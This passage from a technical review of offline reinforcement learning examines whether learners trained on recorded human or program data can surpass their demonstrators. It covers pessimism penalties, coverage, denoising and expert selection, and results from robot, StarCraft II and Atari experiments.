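where f(s, π) is the value of the new policy's choice in state s, and f(s, a) is the value of what the person did. A critic looks for the f that minimises L plus β times a measure of how badly f conflicts with the recorded rewards and transitions. The policy then maximises L against that critic. A larger β makes the learner less pessimistic, because the critic has to stay closer to the data.

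Cheng and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is at least as good as the behaviour policy for every β ≥ 0. Copying the demonstrators makes L exactly zero whichever f the critic picks, so the best policy scores at least zero. The critic can also pick the policy's true value function, which never conflicts with the data, so the score cannot exceed the policy's true improvement over the demonstrators, which must therefore be zero or more. With N recorded steps, the guarantee holds up to an error that shrinks as N grows, provided β grows more slowly than N. At β = 0, the method ignores rewards and imitates the demonstrators. With β proportional to N^(2/3), it also competes with every well-covered policy, and the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/N^(1/3).

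On a simulated hopping robot, ATAC beat the behaviour policy with values of β from 0.01 to 10, while a version that was pessimistic about total reward did so only in a narrow range. But the guarantee assumes that the learner's policy class includes the behaviour policy. On datasets built from human demonstrations, none of the offline methods that Cheng and colleagues compared did as well as the demonstrators, and they suspect that this assumption failed. A network with a simple form of randomness may be unable to reproduce what a person does, in which case the guarantee does not apply.

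### Where "no better than the data" is true

A policy learned from a fixed dataset can outperform the demonstrators' own policies. At the junction where the drivers waited and took the medium gap equally often, the pessimist earned 0.7 and the drivers 0.65. Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, states that without further interaction, no algorithm can learn a policy that "outperforms the behaviours present in the dataset", which is false if "behaviours" means the demonstrators' own policies.

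The statement depends on *all-policy realizability*, the assumption that the learner's class of value functions contains the true value function of every policy. With linear functions, for example, each policy has its own list of weights, and the learner can infer nothing about one policy's weights from another's. A learner that can assume nothing more therefore has no basis for finding a better policy that the data do not cover.

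The theorems allow more because they add a link between policies. In a linear problem, the features determine the rewards and transitions in the same way for every driver, so a cautious driver's data on braking in wet weather applies to any policy that brakes in wet weather. Better data can also provide this link. Che reports a 2024 theorem by Tkachuk and colleagues showing that all-policy realizability is enough to approach the optimum if the dataset contains complete sequences and covers every policy. Che suspected that covering a single policy would also be enough, but knew of no proof.

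The tutorial also redefines the goal of offline learning as matching the behaviour policy. Yet the theorems it presents bound the learner's shortfall against any policy that the data cover, and the bound loosens as coverage worsens. The behaviour policy is the comparator with a coverage coefficient of 1. Che's statement is defensible if "behaviours" includes every covered policy and the learner cannot generalise to actions outside the data.

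### Generalising beyond the record

Many learners do have a way of generalising. Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, analyse pessimism for general function classes, including classes far richer than linear ones. For each policy, their learner keeps every value function that is consistent with the data and takes the lowest value that any of them gives to the starting state. It then chooses the policy for which this lowest value is highest. Leaving out constants and errors from an imperfect function class, its shortfall against any policy π is at most

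(V_max · √C / (1 − γ)) · √(log(|F||Π|/δ) / n) + off-support error

In the first term, V_max is the largest possible total reward, C limits how thinly the data may cover a region that counts as supported, and γ is the discount on later rewards. |F| and |Π| are the numbers of candidate value functions and policies, δ is the chance that the bound fails, and n is the number of recorded steps. The off-support error depends on how often π leaves the supported region and how much the remaining value functions differ there. If they are all the same there, the error is zero, even for actions that nobody took.

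For example, suppose drivers take a bend 1,000 times, half at 40 km/h and half at 50, with average rewards of 0.4 and 0.5. If reward rises in a straight line with speed, 60 would earn 0.6. The ordinary coverage coefficient for 60 is infinite because no driver tried it. Xie and colleagues instead measure how far errors in the value function can grow between the data and the new action, and under the straight-line assumption their coefficient is 10. With the linear penalty of Jin and colleagues and β set to 1, the penalties are about 0.045 at 50 km/h and 0.10 at 60. Subtracting them from the rewards gives scores of 0.455 and 0.50, so a pessimistic algorithm selects 60 even though it is absent from the data.

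A count-based penalty would never allow driving at 60 km/h, since the count for that speed stays at zero, and neither would a KL penalty. Whether ruling it out is correct depends on the road. If the tyres lose their grip at 55 km/h, a straight-line extrapolation from 40 and 50 km/h is wrong, and no amount of data at those two speeds would reveal the error.

Generalising is harder over many steps because errors compound. Che describes a result by Wang and colleagues that, in the worst case, any learner needs on the order of (d/2)^H examples for d features and H steps, even when the data represent every feature well and the value of every policy is linear in the features. With 10 features and 20 steps, that is about 95 trillion examples. Xie and colleagues avoid this by also assuming *completeness*, which means that starting from any function in the class and computing values one step further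 back gives another function in the class. This is a strong assumption, and enlarging the class can break it.

### Is the limit in the data or in the penalty?

One view is that pessimism does not cause the limit, since the lower bounds on loss apply to every algorithm. For a single decision, Xiao and colleagues prove that the worst-case loss is at least of the order of 1/√n, where n is the number of trials of the least tested action. For sequences of decisions, *The Curse of Passive Data Collection* (2021) suggests that pessimism has no major worst-case advantage over taking the estimates at face value. If so, removing pessimism would not raise the limit.

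In *Online Learning with Off-Policy Feedback*, Gabbianelli, Papini and Neu (2022) study a learner that chooses an action in every round but sees only the reward of an action that someone else chose, so it learns nothing from its own choices. If the other person never takes a particular action, the learner cannot hope to compete with a policy that relies on it. Gabbianelli and colleagues find that pessimism helps even here, because it makes the guarantee depend on how well the data cover the policy the learner is compared with. The standard guarantee without pessimism depends instead on the rarest action.

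The opposing view is that worst-case bounds describe the least favourable problem that fits the assumptions, and real problems often have more structure. If 60 km/h is safe and the learner has good reason to expect this, a penalty that forbids it holds the learner back. Xie and colleagues warn that excessive pessimism can prevent the discovery of good policies, and they criticise methods that penalise each state and action separately.

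The type of penalty also matters. Like the KL penalty, the *proximal* penalties that Buckman and colleagues analyse penalise any departure from the recorded behaviour, so they can hold the learner back even with infinite data, when missing information cannot be the cause. In that analysis, learning becomes pure imitation once the penalty strength α reaches 1 − γ, which is 1% of full strength when γ = 0.99.

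Each view is right about some actions. If the dataset contains no evidence about an action, the limit comes from the data, and a learner without the pessimism penalty could only guess the action's value. If the dataset does support a sound inference about the action, the penalty can keep the policy from doing as well as the data allow. An offline learner often cannot check whether its inference is sound, because the dataset lacks the evidence that would settle the question.

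### When a learner can do without pessimism

In the simplest case, the dataset has broad coverage, and the maximum in Buckman and colleagues' bound is small even at α = 0. *Towards More Efficient, Robust, Instance-adaptive, and Generalizable Sequential Decision making* (2025) cites an earlier observation that sufficiently diverse data might reduce the need for pessimism. Records of competent people seldom have such coverage, because they avoid most of the actions available to them.

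Another case is a learner that aims for the best average result instead of the best guarantee. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) considers a learner that starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution over what the rewards might be, and updates it with the data. The paper proves that always picking the action with the highest expected reward, with no penalty, does at least as well as any other policy, including the pessimistic one, on average over the problems the prior describes.

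The expected reward under a prior differs from the recorded average, so this is consistent with the example of 1,000 actions, in which picking the highest average almost always led to a bad choice. Suppose each reward is a success or a failure, and the prior is equivalent to two successes in four earlier trials of each action. The good action, with 9,900 successes in 10,000 trials, then has an expected reward of 0.99. A bad action that succeeded on its only trial has 0.60, so the learner chooses correctly. At the junction, the same prior gives 0.60 for waiting, 0.64 for the medium gap and 0.60 for darting. The learner takes the medium gap, which the pessimist refuses.

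*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) applies the Bayesian approach to sequences of decisions, using learned models of the world. It formally proves that the approach has an advantage in some cases, but the proof does not show how common those cases are.

These results depend on the prior being roughly right, which is difficult to ensure with human data. The prior above gives an untried action an expected reward of 0.5, so if every recorded action averaged 0.45, the learner would prefer an action that no driver had tried. Drivers leave some actions untried through habit or caution, but they avoid many others because they know those actions would cause a crash. A prior that treats untried actions as average leaves out this knowledge.

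## How can a learner confined to human actions beat every human it learned from?

A learner can outperform everyone in its data using only actions those people took. People make occasional mistakes, do different parts of a task well, and know different subjects. The learner can therefore beat all of them by avoiding their mistakes, combining the good parts of their attempts, or imitating whoever knows the subject at hand.

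### Ten steps without a mistake

Suppose a task has ten steps and a wrong action at any step causes failure. If people choose correctly 80% of the time at each step, they complete the task with probability 0.8¹⁰, or 10.7%. A perfect clone does no better, because it makes the same mistakes at the same rate. But the data cover the correct action at every step, so the best policy limited to covered actions always chooses correctly and completes the task every time.

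A learner that uses rewards can find this policy even though most attempts fail. Of 100 recorded attempts, about 13 reach the tenth step and 11 of those finish, enough to show which final action earns the reward. The learner then gives a high value to the state before that action, and so to the correct ninth action, which leads to that state. Repeating this for earlier actions carries the value back to the first step.

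The best covered policy takes the correct tenth action in every attempt, while people take it in 10.7% of attempts. The coverage coefficient is therefore 1/0.107, or about 9.3, and each further step multiplies it by 1.25.

| Steps | People's success rate | Coverage coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 3.1 |
| 10 | 10.7% | 9.3 |
| 20 | 1.2% | 87 |
| 50 | 0.0014% | 70,000 |

Longer tasks leave more room to beat people but need far more data. With 50 steps, even 10,000 attempts would probably include no success, and the learner would know almost nothing about the later steps. Recording attempts that start partway through would help a lot. If the starting points were spread evenly over the 50 steps, the coefficient would be only 62.5.

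The best covered policy is also fairly close to human behaviour. Always choosing an action that people choose 80% of the time adds 0.22 nats of KL divergence per step, or 2.2 nats over ten steps. If finishing earns a reward of 1 and the KL penalty has weight 0.25, the best policy under the penalty succeeds 87% of the time. A learner can therefore far outperform humans even under a penalty that keeps it close to their actions.

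The same exponential growth can occur in imitation without rewards. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) study a learner that sees a noisy expert and tries to match the expert without the noise. If noise replaces the expert's choice a fraction η of the time, the number of recorded attempts the learner needs can grow as (1 − η)^−(H+2), where H is the number of steps. At η = 0.2, that is again a factor of 1.25 per step. The exponential growth disappears if the learner makes its own attempts and asks the noisy expert what to do in each state it reaches.

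One of their experiments closely resembles the ten-step task. A small neural network had to add 31 numbers and give the remainder after division by 7, writing out its working. Its teacher had a 20% chance of error at each point in the working, and after the first error it wrote only random symbols. The student learned nothing from cloning the teacher, even with more than a million examples. It also failed with standard methods in which it queried the teacher while sampling its own answers at random. It reached perfect accuracy when it always wrote its own most likely next symbol and asked the teacher for advice along the way. The student surpassed its teacher, but it needed fresh advice that no fixed record contains.

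### Joining parts of different attempts

Recombination can work even if no recorded attempt completes the whole task. Suppose one person always performs the first five steps correctly and then stops, while another always starts at the sixth and finishes. The learner uses the second person's data to assign a high value to the state before step six, then passes that value back through the first person's steps. The resulting policy performs the first five steps and continues to the end.

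*Trajectory stitching*, or combining parts of different recorded sequences, depends on how the learner uses rewards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* contrasts value-based methods with Decision Transformer, a model that learns to reproduce recorded sequences of actions given the total reward that followed. Its designers can set a high target reward, but the model may not reliably produce a combination that no recorded sequence contains.

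Van Remmerden, Bukhsh and Zhang (2025), in *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality*, tested recombination on factory scheduling, in which a learner repeatedly assigns operations to machines, trying to finish all the jobs as early as possible. They trained their method, which uses the CQL penalty, on schedules from several existing programs, including one that chose at random. The learned policies matched or outperformed the programs that produced their data. When trained only on random schedules, the method also outperformed the simulator-trained learners they tested.

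Random schedules even made better training data than those from stronger scheduling programs, because they included a wider range of choices in each state. It also helps that every assignment brings an immediate reward that reflects the final goal, and that a bad schedule has the same number of steps as a good one. In the ten-step task, by contrast, early mistakes leave the later steps poorly covered. Competent people make less varied choices than a random program, so their records may offer fewer parts to recombine.

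### When to use rewards instead of copying

Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, compare the two approaches on tasks where the total reward is at most 1. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their upper bounds on the shortfall from the best policy are

Cloning: (C\* − 1)H + SH/N

Pessimistic offline learning: √(C\*SH/N) + C\*SH/N

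C\* is the best policy's coverage coefficient, H is the effective length of the task, S is the number of states and N is the number of recorded steps. More data shrink both terms for the pessimistic learner but only the second term for cloning, because cloning's first term reflects the demonstrators' mistakes, which remain in the clone however much data it has. If the demonstrators are perfect, C\* is 1 and cloning is about as good as any method can be in the worst case.

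Even with near-perfect demonstrators, rewards can help if the task has few *critical states*, where only a few actions are good enough. A robot crossing a wide room can take many routes, but at a narrow doorway it has to steer precisely. A learner that uses rewards quickly finds that many actions work in the open room, whereas cloning trains it to copy the particular ones the expert took. Kumar, Hong and colleagues prove that one type of offline learner can match or beat cloning if an attempt contains about one critical state on average. The proof assumes that the data cover every state well.

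This argument does not apply to the ten-step task, because every step of that task is critical. The learner's advantage there comes instead from ignoring the demonstrators' mistakes.

Long tasks can also favour offline learning if the data include some mistakes and cover the best policy well. Kumar, Hong and colleagues show that the pessimistic learner's shortfall can then grow with √H, where H is the number of steps in the task, while the shortfall of a clone trained on the same amount of expert data grows with H. A pessimistic learner with worse demonstrators can therefore outperform a clone of experts, because it can learn from their mistakes what to avoid and how to recover.

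They tested this on simulated robot arms. On a 40-step task, cloning an expert succeeded 33% of the time, while CQL trained on the same amount of data from a noisier expert succeeded 92% of the time. On an 80-step task, the rates were 15% and 86%. CQL trained on the clean expert data succeeded only 24% of the time on the longer task, even after careful tuning, so most of the improvement came from the more varied data. The experts in these tests were scripted programs, whose errors may be easier to correct than people's.

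### Removing occasional errors

Copying the majority filters out occasional errors without using rewards, and in the ten-step task it always succeeds. A model that imitates people can do this by lowering its *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses. At temperature 1, the model takes each action with the probability it learned from the data, while near 0 it almost always takes the most likely action.

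In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) define transcendence as a model outperforming every expert who produced its data. They prove that a model sampled at temperature 1 cannot do this if each expert contributes equally to the data for every kind of situation. A perfect imitator's average reward is then the average of the experts' rewards, which cannot exceed the best expert's.

Lowering the temperature can change the result because it acts like a majority vote. Suppose two experts each pick the right action 40% of the time, but when they are wrong, one always picks action X and the other always picks action Y. Their combined choices are 40% right, 30% X and 30% Y, so a low-temperature imitator picks the right action every time, although both experts are usually wrong.

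To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained models to predict the next move in human games from the chess site Lichess. The models saw only the text of each game, without the board or the players' ratings. Each model was trained only on games by players rated up to a certain level. The researchers then measured its strength in 300 games against three levels of Stockfish, a strong chess program.

- The model trained on players rated up to 1000 reached roughly 1450 to 1500 at temperature 0.001.
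- The model trained on players rated up to 1300 reached about 1500 at the same temperature.
- The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass its players at any temperature tested, from 0.001 to 1.5.

The first two models surpassed their players only at low temperatures. For the model capped at 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per position. Most of the gain came from a small share of positions, where the lower temperature prevented serious blunders.

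Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed because stronger players make less varied mistakes. They measured how much players' moves varied in common positions and found less variety at each higher rating cap. In their explanation, a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random errors, but a player rated 1500 does not resemble a player rated 2000 who makes random errors. This fits the results, but the evidence comes from three models, and the measure leaves out most middle-game positions, which are almost all unique. A limit on how well a small model can play without seeing the board might produce a similar pattern.

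The researchers call the effect "just denoising of errors". They say it gives no evidence that a model can reason in new ways or devise solutions beyond a human expert's ability.

### When people make the same mistake

Majority voting works well only if people's errors differ. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives a formula for the number of independent votes that N correlated votes are worth:

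N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between the errors of any two voters. At ρ = 0.3, eight votes are worth 2.6 independent ones, and even an unlimited number are worth only 3.3.

A majority vote can do worse than its best voter when voters share the same errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 AI models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but the vote often missed the correct answer because models that were wrong tended to choose the same wrong option. Human voters who share a misconception would cause the same problem.

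In the ten-step task, suppose people choose correctly only 40% of the time and make the same mistake the other 60%. Copying the majority now fails every time. A learner that uses rewards can still find the correct actions, since people sometimes take them, but it needs a much larger record because only about one human attempt in 9,500 succeeds.

### Choosing the right expert

If different people know different subjects, a learner can do better by following the right person for each question than by taking a vote. It can do this without explicitly choosing an expert. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, points out that people tend to write about what they know, so a model that predicts the typical answer to a question about insects will sound like an entomologist.

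Suppose a lawyer and a doctor each answer 90% of questions correctly in their own field and 30% in the other. On an even mix of questions, each scores 60%. If each supplies 80% of the training answers in their own field and 20% in the other, a clone sampled at temperature 1 scores 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%. It beats both people without lowering the temperature. This does not contradict the proof by Zhang and colleagues, which assumes that each expert contributes equally to every field.

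The clone loses its advantage if both people write equally about both fields, and it does worse than either person if they write mostly about the field they don't know. If only 20% of the text on each field comes from its specialist, the clone's score falls to 42%. Cunningham cites astrology and conspiracy theories as subjects where the people who talk most may be the least accurate.

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang et al., 2025) tested these ideas by training language models on text from simulated experts. The text described a fictional world, so the models could not have learned its facts elsewhere. In the error-removal test, each expert knew a random 20% of the facts and made independent mistakes about the rest. With 100 experts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. In the expert-choice test, each expert knew as little as 1% of the facts, concentrated in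 particular subjects. With enough experts who wrote mostly about what they knew, the model was almost always right.

The simulation shows the conditions for success but not how often human writing meets them. Real experts may share mistakes or write confidently outside their fields, and a model may have no reward or test that reveals whom to trust.

### A chess engine that plays only recognisably good moves

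A chess engine that searches as deeply as the strongest programs could plausibly beat everyone in a group of people, even if it could play only moves that the group would recognise as good. Each player overlooks some of those moves, while the engine can pick the best one in every position. Even weak players often consider strong moves. At temperature 1, the model that Zhang and colleagues trained on players rated up to 1000 played Stockfish's top move 22.6% of the time.

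The restricted engine would still be weaker than an unrestricted one. Chess programs beat people partly by making moves that look bad to most players but turn out to be good, and the restriction excludes those moves. The engine can work out the consequences of any move from the rules of chess, so it loses strength because its designers chose to restrict it, not because it lacks information.

The restriction also does not ensure that people understand the engine's play. They may approve of a move for one reason when it works for another. Because the engine calculates so much further ahead than they do, this could be true of many of the moves that both rate highly. People would then find the game going surprisingly well without knowing why.

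Alternatively, designers could rely on people's judgement of positions rather than moves, since a good position is often easier to recognise than to reach. The engine could search for a short sequence of moves to a position that its user considers good but could reach only with luck, then repeat this. Over a whole game, it could play far above the user's level, though still below an engine free to play for the win. Whether that is enough depends on how strong the designers need the engine to be and how reliably the user judges positions.

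### Actions that nobody took

Removing errors, joining attempts and choosing between experts would not help if nobody in the record ever chose correctly at the seventh step of the ten-step task.

Cunningham makes a similar distinction for models that answer questions. A model that reduces noise and combines expertise can have a lower average error than the best person. To beat the best human answer to each question, it needs another ability, such as inferring an answer from several people's knowledge or noticing a pattern they missed.

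Abreu and colleagues tested that kind of inference with questions that required two facts, each known to a different expert. For example, a question might ask where a book's author was born when one expert knows who wrote the book and another knows the writer's birthplace. The model answered 34% of these questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule, and more than 60% when it wrote down the intermediate fact first. It combined known facts into answers that no single expert could give, but Abreu and colleagues note that their framework does not cover the discovery of new skills.

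If people cannot reliably perform a task, one solution is to help them produce better demonstrations. *Learning Beyond What Humans Can Demonstrate* (Song, Mittal and Jain, 2026) describes three tasks that skilled remote robot operators completed in at most one attempt out of ten, such as moving a plate of small tomatoes without spilling any. An AI coding system wrote software that limited risky movements, and revised it after examining recordings of the attempts. With this software, the operators succeeded 70–90% of the time. Robots trained on the new data, with the same software still limiting their movements, succeeded 60–70% of the time. The original attempts contained too few successes to copy, so the improvement depended on collecting new demonstrations.

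## What have offline methods trained on human data achieved?

Some offline methods have beaten behavioral clones trained on the same human data, while others have done much worse. Few experiments compare offline methods with the people who supplied the data. Beating a clone is a lower standard than beating its demonstrators, because a clone's small copying errors can lead it into situations missing from the data.

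### A robot hand and a kitchen

Kumar and colleagues, who introduced CQL in 2020, tested it on human demonstrations from D4RL, a public collection of datasets for offline reinforcement learning. In one set of tasks, a simulated robot hand must turn a pen, hammer a nail, open a door or move a ball. Scores are scaled so that random behaviour gets 0 and an expert gets 100.

| Task | Clone | CQL (two versions) |
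|---|---|---|
| Pen | 34.4 | 37.5 and 55.8 |
| Hammer | 1.5 | 4.4 and 2.1 |
| Door | 0.5 | 9.9 and 9.1 |
| Ball | 0.0 | 0.2 and 0.35 |

Both versions of CQL beat the clone on every task, but apart from the pen task, all the scores are close to those of random behaviour. When the dataset combined human demonstrations with a clone's own attempts, the clone beat CQL on the pen task, scoring 56.9 compared with about 40.

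In the other set, a robot arm has to move several objects in a kitchen, such as a microwave door and a kettle, and earns a reward for each one it puts in the right position. The clone scored between 33.8 and 47.5 on the three datasets, and the main version of CQL scored between 43.8 and 51.0. These figures come from an early version of the kitchen data, so they are not comparable with later ones. CQL beat the clones on most of these tasks. Kumar and colleagues did not compare it with the demonstrators, but its scores are far below expert level.

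### Robot operators of different skill

Offline reinforcement learning did badly in a larger test on human data. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) recorded people controlling robot arms remotely to create a collection known as robomimic. For each of five simulated tasks, one experienced operator gave 200 demonstrations. For four of the tasks, six operators also gave 50 demonstrations each. Two of the six were experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced.

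They trained BCQ, CQL and two behavioral clones on the recordings: an ordinary clone that sees only the current state, and one with memory that also uses recent history. BCQ and CQL received a reward only for completing the task. The table shows how often each method succeeded.

| Task | Operators | Clone | Clone with memory | BCQ | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a can in a bin | One | 95% | 100% | 89% | 38% |
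| Put a can in a bin | Six | 86% | 100% | 63% | 22% |
| Fit a nut on a rod | One | 79% | 84% | 50% | 5% |
| Fit a nut on a rod | Six | 53% | 78% | 14% | 1% |
| Pass a hammer between two arms | One | 17% | 71% | 7% | 0% |
| Pass a hammer between two arms | Six | 11% | 65% | 3% | 0% |

Neither BCQ nor CQL beat ordinary behavioral cloning on any of the human datasets. But BCQ worked well on recordings of a program at different stages of its training, where it lifted a cube 91% of the time, compared with 65% for behavioral cloning, so the difficulty had something to do with the human data.

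Mandlekar and colleagues point out that people's actions depend on more than what is in front of them. An operator may be partway through a plan or correcting a slip made a moment ago. The success of the clone with memory supports this explanation. This dependence on the past also matters for value-based methods, which assume that the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next.

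Another possible cause is that the reward carried little information. When every recorded attempt succeeds, a good operator's reward differs from a poor one's only because of how long each took. But Mandlekar and colleagues also ran a test with a much more informative reward. For each of 100 starting positions, one operator put the can in the bin once and threw it outside once. A learner that uses rewards should easily tell these attempts apart, yet BCQ succeeded only 45% of the time and CQL 6%, compared with 64% for the ordinary clone and 70% for the clone with memory. The best result, 75%, came from IRIS, which combines memory with learned values.

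The data in this test contained as many good attempts as bad ones, so a shortage of good examples cannot explain the failure. Adding 100 demonstrations from the worst operators to 100 from the best lowered BCQ's success rate on the nut task from 32% to 15%, while the clone with memory improved from 66% to 73%.

All these success rates are somewhat inflated, because Mandlekar and colleagues tested many versions of each policy in the simulator and reported the best. The human operators complete the tasks in their demonstrations, so a robot could at most match them on this measure. The clone with memory did so on the can task, but no method did on the harder tasks. Success rates don't measure whether a robot was faster or smoother than its operators.

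### StarCraft II from recorded games

StarCraft II provided a much larger test. In this computer game, two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, and each sees only the parts of the map near their own units. DeepMind's AlphaStar (2019) first learned to imitate human players and then improved by playing. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues, 2023) tested how well a system could play if it learned only from the recorded human games.

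The dataset contains 1.4 million games from the official online rankings, all between players in the top 22%, and amounts to more than 30 years of play. The only reward comes at the end of each game: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.

A player's action combines several choices, such as what to do, which units should do it, where, and how long to wait before acting again. These choices allow roughly 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, compared with 18 in an Atari game. The recordings contain about 3.5 billion decisions, so they cover almost none of the possible actions in any situation.

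Every agent started from behaviour cloning. The network received each player's rating as an input during training, and in tests the researchers set this input to the highest rating. This clone won 84% of its games against a strong bot built into the game, and 88% when the researchers lowered its temperature slightly. Further training on about 22,000 recordings of wins by top players raised these figures to about 90% and 95%. Training only on top players' games from the start gave a win rate of just 65%, because there were too few such games.

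Most established offline methods did no better than the clone. Ordinary Q-learning won no games against the bot. BCQ and three other methods that estimate the value of each action won 83–84%, about the same as the clone.

Mathieu and colleagues found a likely reason when they tested an *actor-critic* method on StarCraft. In this method, the actor chooses actions and the critic estimates the chance of winning, normally updating its estimate as the actor changes. With these updates, the win rate rose at first but fell as the actor moved further from human play. Stopping at the peak would have kept the improvement, but finding the peak requires playing games, which the training rules did not allow.

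MuZero, a planning method, had a similar problem. It searches ahead using a learned model of the game, and normally trains its policy to choose the moves that the search recommends. When the policy was trained this way on the human recordings, it soon settled on a few actions whose values MuZero had overestimated.

The successful methods, including an actor-critic version, evaluated only the human policy and improved on it once, as in the one-step methods described earlier.

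1. A network learns to predict each player's next action, and also who will win from each position if people carry on playing as usual. It predicted the eventual winner in 72% of positions.
2. The researchers freeze the predictions of who will win.
3. The actor starts as a copy of the clone. Training makes a recorded action more likely if it led to a better outcome than the critic predicted, and less likely if it led to a worse one.
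4. The actor changes only what to do and when to act next. The clone still makes the other choices, such as which units to use.

The frozen critic estimates how games turn out when people play them, and the recordings show those outcomes. This is easier than estimating how a new policy would do, which requires guessing about games that nobody played.

A version of MuZero that learned to imitate people and searched only during play also worked. It selected about 20 actions to which its model of human play gave high probability, looked ahead from each one, and used the results to choose among them.

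The table compares these agents by Elo rating, which predicts how often one player will beat another. The built-in bot is rated 1000.

| Agent | Elo rating | Wins against the bot |
|---|---|---|
| Clone from the 2019 AlphaStar project | 1171 | 75% |
| New clone | 1380 | 88% |
| New clone with extra training on top players' wins | 1485 | 95% |
| Actor-critic with a frozen critic | 1548 | 98% |
| The same, with an adjustment for stability | 1563 | 97% |
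| MuZero with search only during play | 1578 | 95% |
| AlphaStar after online training | 2968 | 100% |

The three successful offline agents won 90–93% of their games against the 2019 clone. These win rates overstate how much the agents gained from using rewards, because the new clone was already much better than the 2019 one. Better cloning accounts for about half of the 407-point rating difference between the best offline agent and the 2019 clone. The ratings predict that the best agent would win about 76% of games against the new clone and about 63% against the version of that clone with extra training on games that top players won.

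Mathieu and colleagues did not report any games against people, so their results do not show whether the offline agents could beat the average player in the data. The agents probably could not beat the best players. AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level, the highest rank in the game, after its online training, and the difference in ratings implies that the best offline agent would beat AlphaStar only about once in 3,000 games. This figure is very rough because AlphaStar won every game against the opponents used to rate it. AlphaStar also used several orders of magnitude more computing power and a separate network for each of the game's three races, so its advantage does not come from online training alone.

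The researchers suggest reasons for the difficulty besides poor coverage. Winning is the correct goal in StarCraft, but a win is weak evidence of good play, since the winner of a game between two beginners would lose to the loser of a game between two professionals. It is also hard to tell from a single result at the end of the game which of the many earlier decisions mattered.

### Forty Atari games

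*Offline Q-Learning on Diverse Multi-Task Data Both Scales And Generalizes* (2022) reports a more positive result, though its demonstrator was a program. The researchers used a form of CQL to train one large network on recordings of DQN, an earlier learning program, as it learned to play 40 Atari games. They scaled scores so that random play was 0% and a human player was 100%, then averaged the middle half to limit the effect of extreme scores.

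The weaker dataset contained the first fifth of the program's training, with an average score of 51%. The learned policy scored 77.8% and outscored a clone with the same network design on 31 of the 40 games. A decision transformer, which imitates play that led to high scores, scored 30.6%. When trained on recordings of the program's whole training, which averaged 93.5%, the learned policy scored 114.1% and the decision transformer 111.8%.

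The policy therefore beat the average of its demonstrations in both cases, and also beat the human benchmark in the second. But each dataset mixes early, clumsy play with later, better play, so the policy can beat the average without beating the program at its best. Performance also varied widely between games. With the weaker dataset, the policy scored 351 on Breakout, where the human player scored 30.5, but only about 1,000 on Seaquest, where the human scored 42,000.

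These experiments show that pessimistic learning can work at large scale. The recordings suited it better than most human data would, because they came from a program that was still learning, and such a program makes many kinds of mistakes and often tries different actions in similar situations.

### Does a weaker penalty help?

Removing the pessimism penalty lowered scores in the Atari experiments, whereas weakening it should have raised them if pessimism was limiting performance. On the larger dataset, the score fell from 114.1% to 13.5%, and the policy played many games worse than random. It did slightly better without the penalty on only six of the 40 games. When the researchers trained a network on six games, the score fell less, from 223% to 188%.

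Removing the penalty shows that some penalty was useful, but not that its strength was ideal. Other parts of the system also had large effects. With the penalty still in place, changing how the network represented screen positions raised the score from 68.9% to 114.1%, so the penalty cannot have been the only limit.

Varied data can also make a penalty unnecessary. In *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*, Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022) had programs explore in simulations of robots and other physical systems without any reward, mostly by seeking new or unpredictable situations. They then added rewards to the recordings and trained several algorithms on them. TD3, which has no penalty, usually outperformed TD3+BC, CQL and another offline method. Because the data in this approach, called ExORL, are varied, the algorithm has less need to guess about untested actions.

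On two tasks, the best results matched or exceeded those of online learning. On a third, which required a robot to run, they fell well short of the best possible performance. Yarats and colleagues think this is because the exploring programs rarely reached the situations where the robot earns high rewards. Removing the penalty could not add those situations to the data.

Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, directly tested different penalty strengths using a method like TD3+BC. The table shows results with 10 million recorded steps for a four-legged robot navigating a maze and for a walking robot trained on ExORL-style exploratory data. Scores and penalty strengths can be compared only within a column.

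| Penalty strength | Maze | Walking robot |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 58 | – |
| 1 | 59 | 267 |
| 0.3 | 52 | – |
| 0.1 | 12 | 397 |
| 0.01 | – | 425 |
| 0 | – | 412 |

In the maze, performance collapsed when the penalty was too weak. For the walking robot, a strong penalty lowered the score by more than a third from its best, and no penalty worked about as well as a very weak one. With only 100,000 steps of data, the penalty's strength mattered even more in the maze. The score was 48 at a strength of 1, about 20 at both 3 and 0.3, and 0 at 0.1. Liu and colleagues' tests of TD3+BC showed a similar rise and fall.

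How a method stays close to the data can matter as much as how strongly. Park and colleagues compared their method with weighted cloning, the final step of IQL, using the same value estimates for both. Weighted cloning did clearly better in only one of 16 comparisons, and with one set of estimates for the walking robot it averaged 99, compared with 191 for their method. Weighted cloning produces actions that lie between recorded ones, while their method can go slightly beyond them if the estimated values keep rising. In this case, the form of the constraint kept the learner from making an improvement that its value estimates already indicated.

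These tests of penalty strength all used data generated by programs, so they are weaker evidence about human data. In StarCraft, where the data came from humans, moving further from human play eventually made the agents worse because their value estimates became unreliable. A looser constraint would have helped only if those estimates had been better. In the robomimic test with paired good and bad attempts, the learners failed even though the data included plenty of examples of the right actions.

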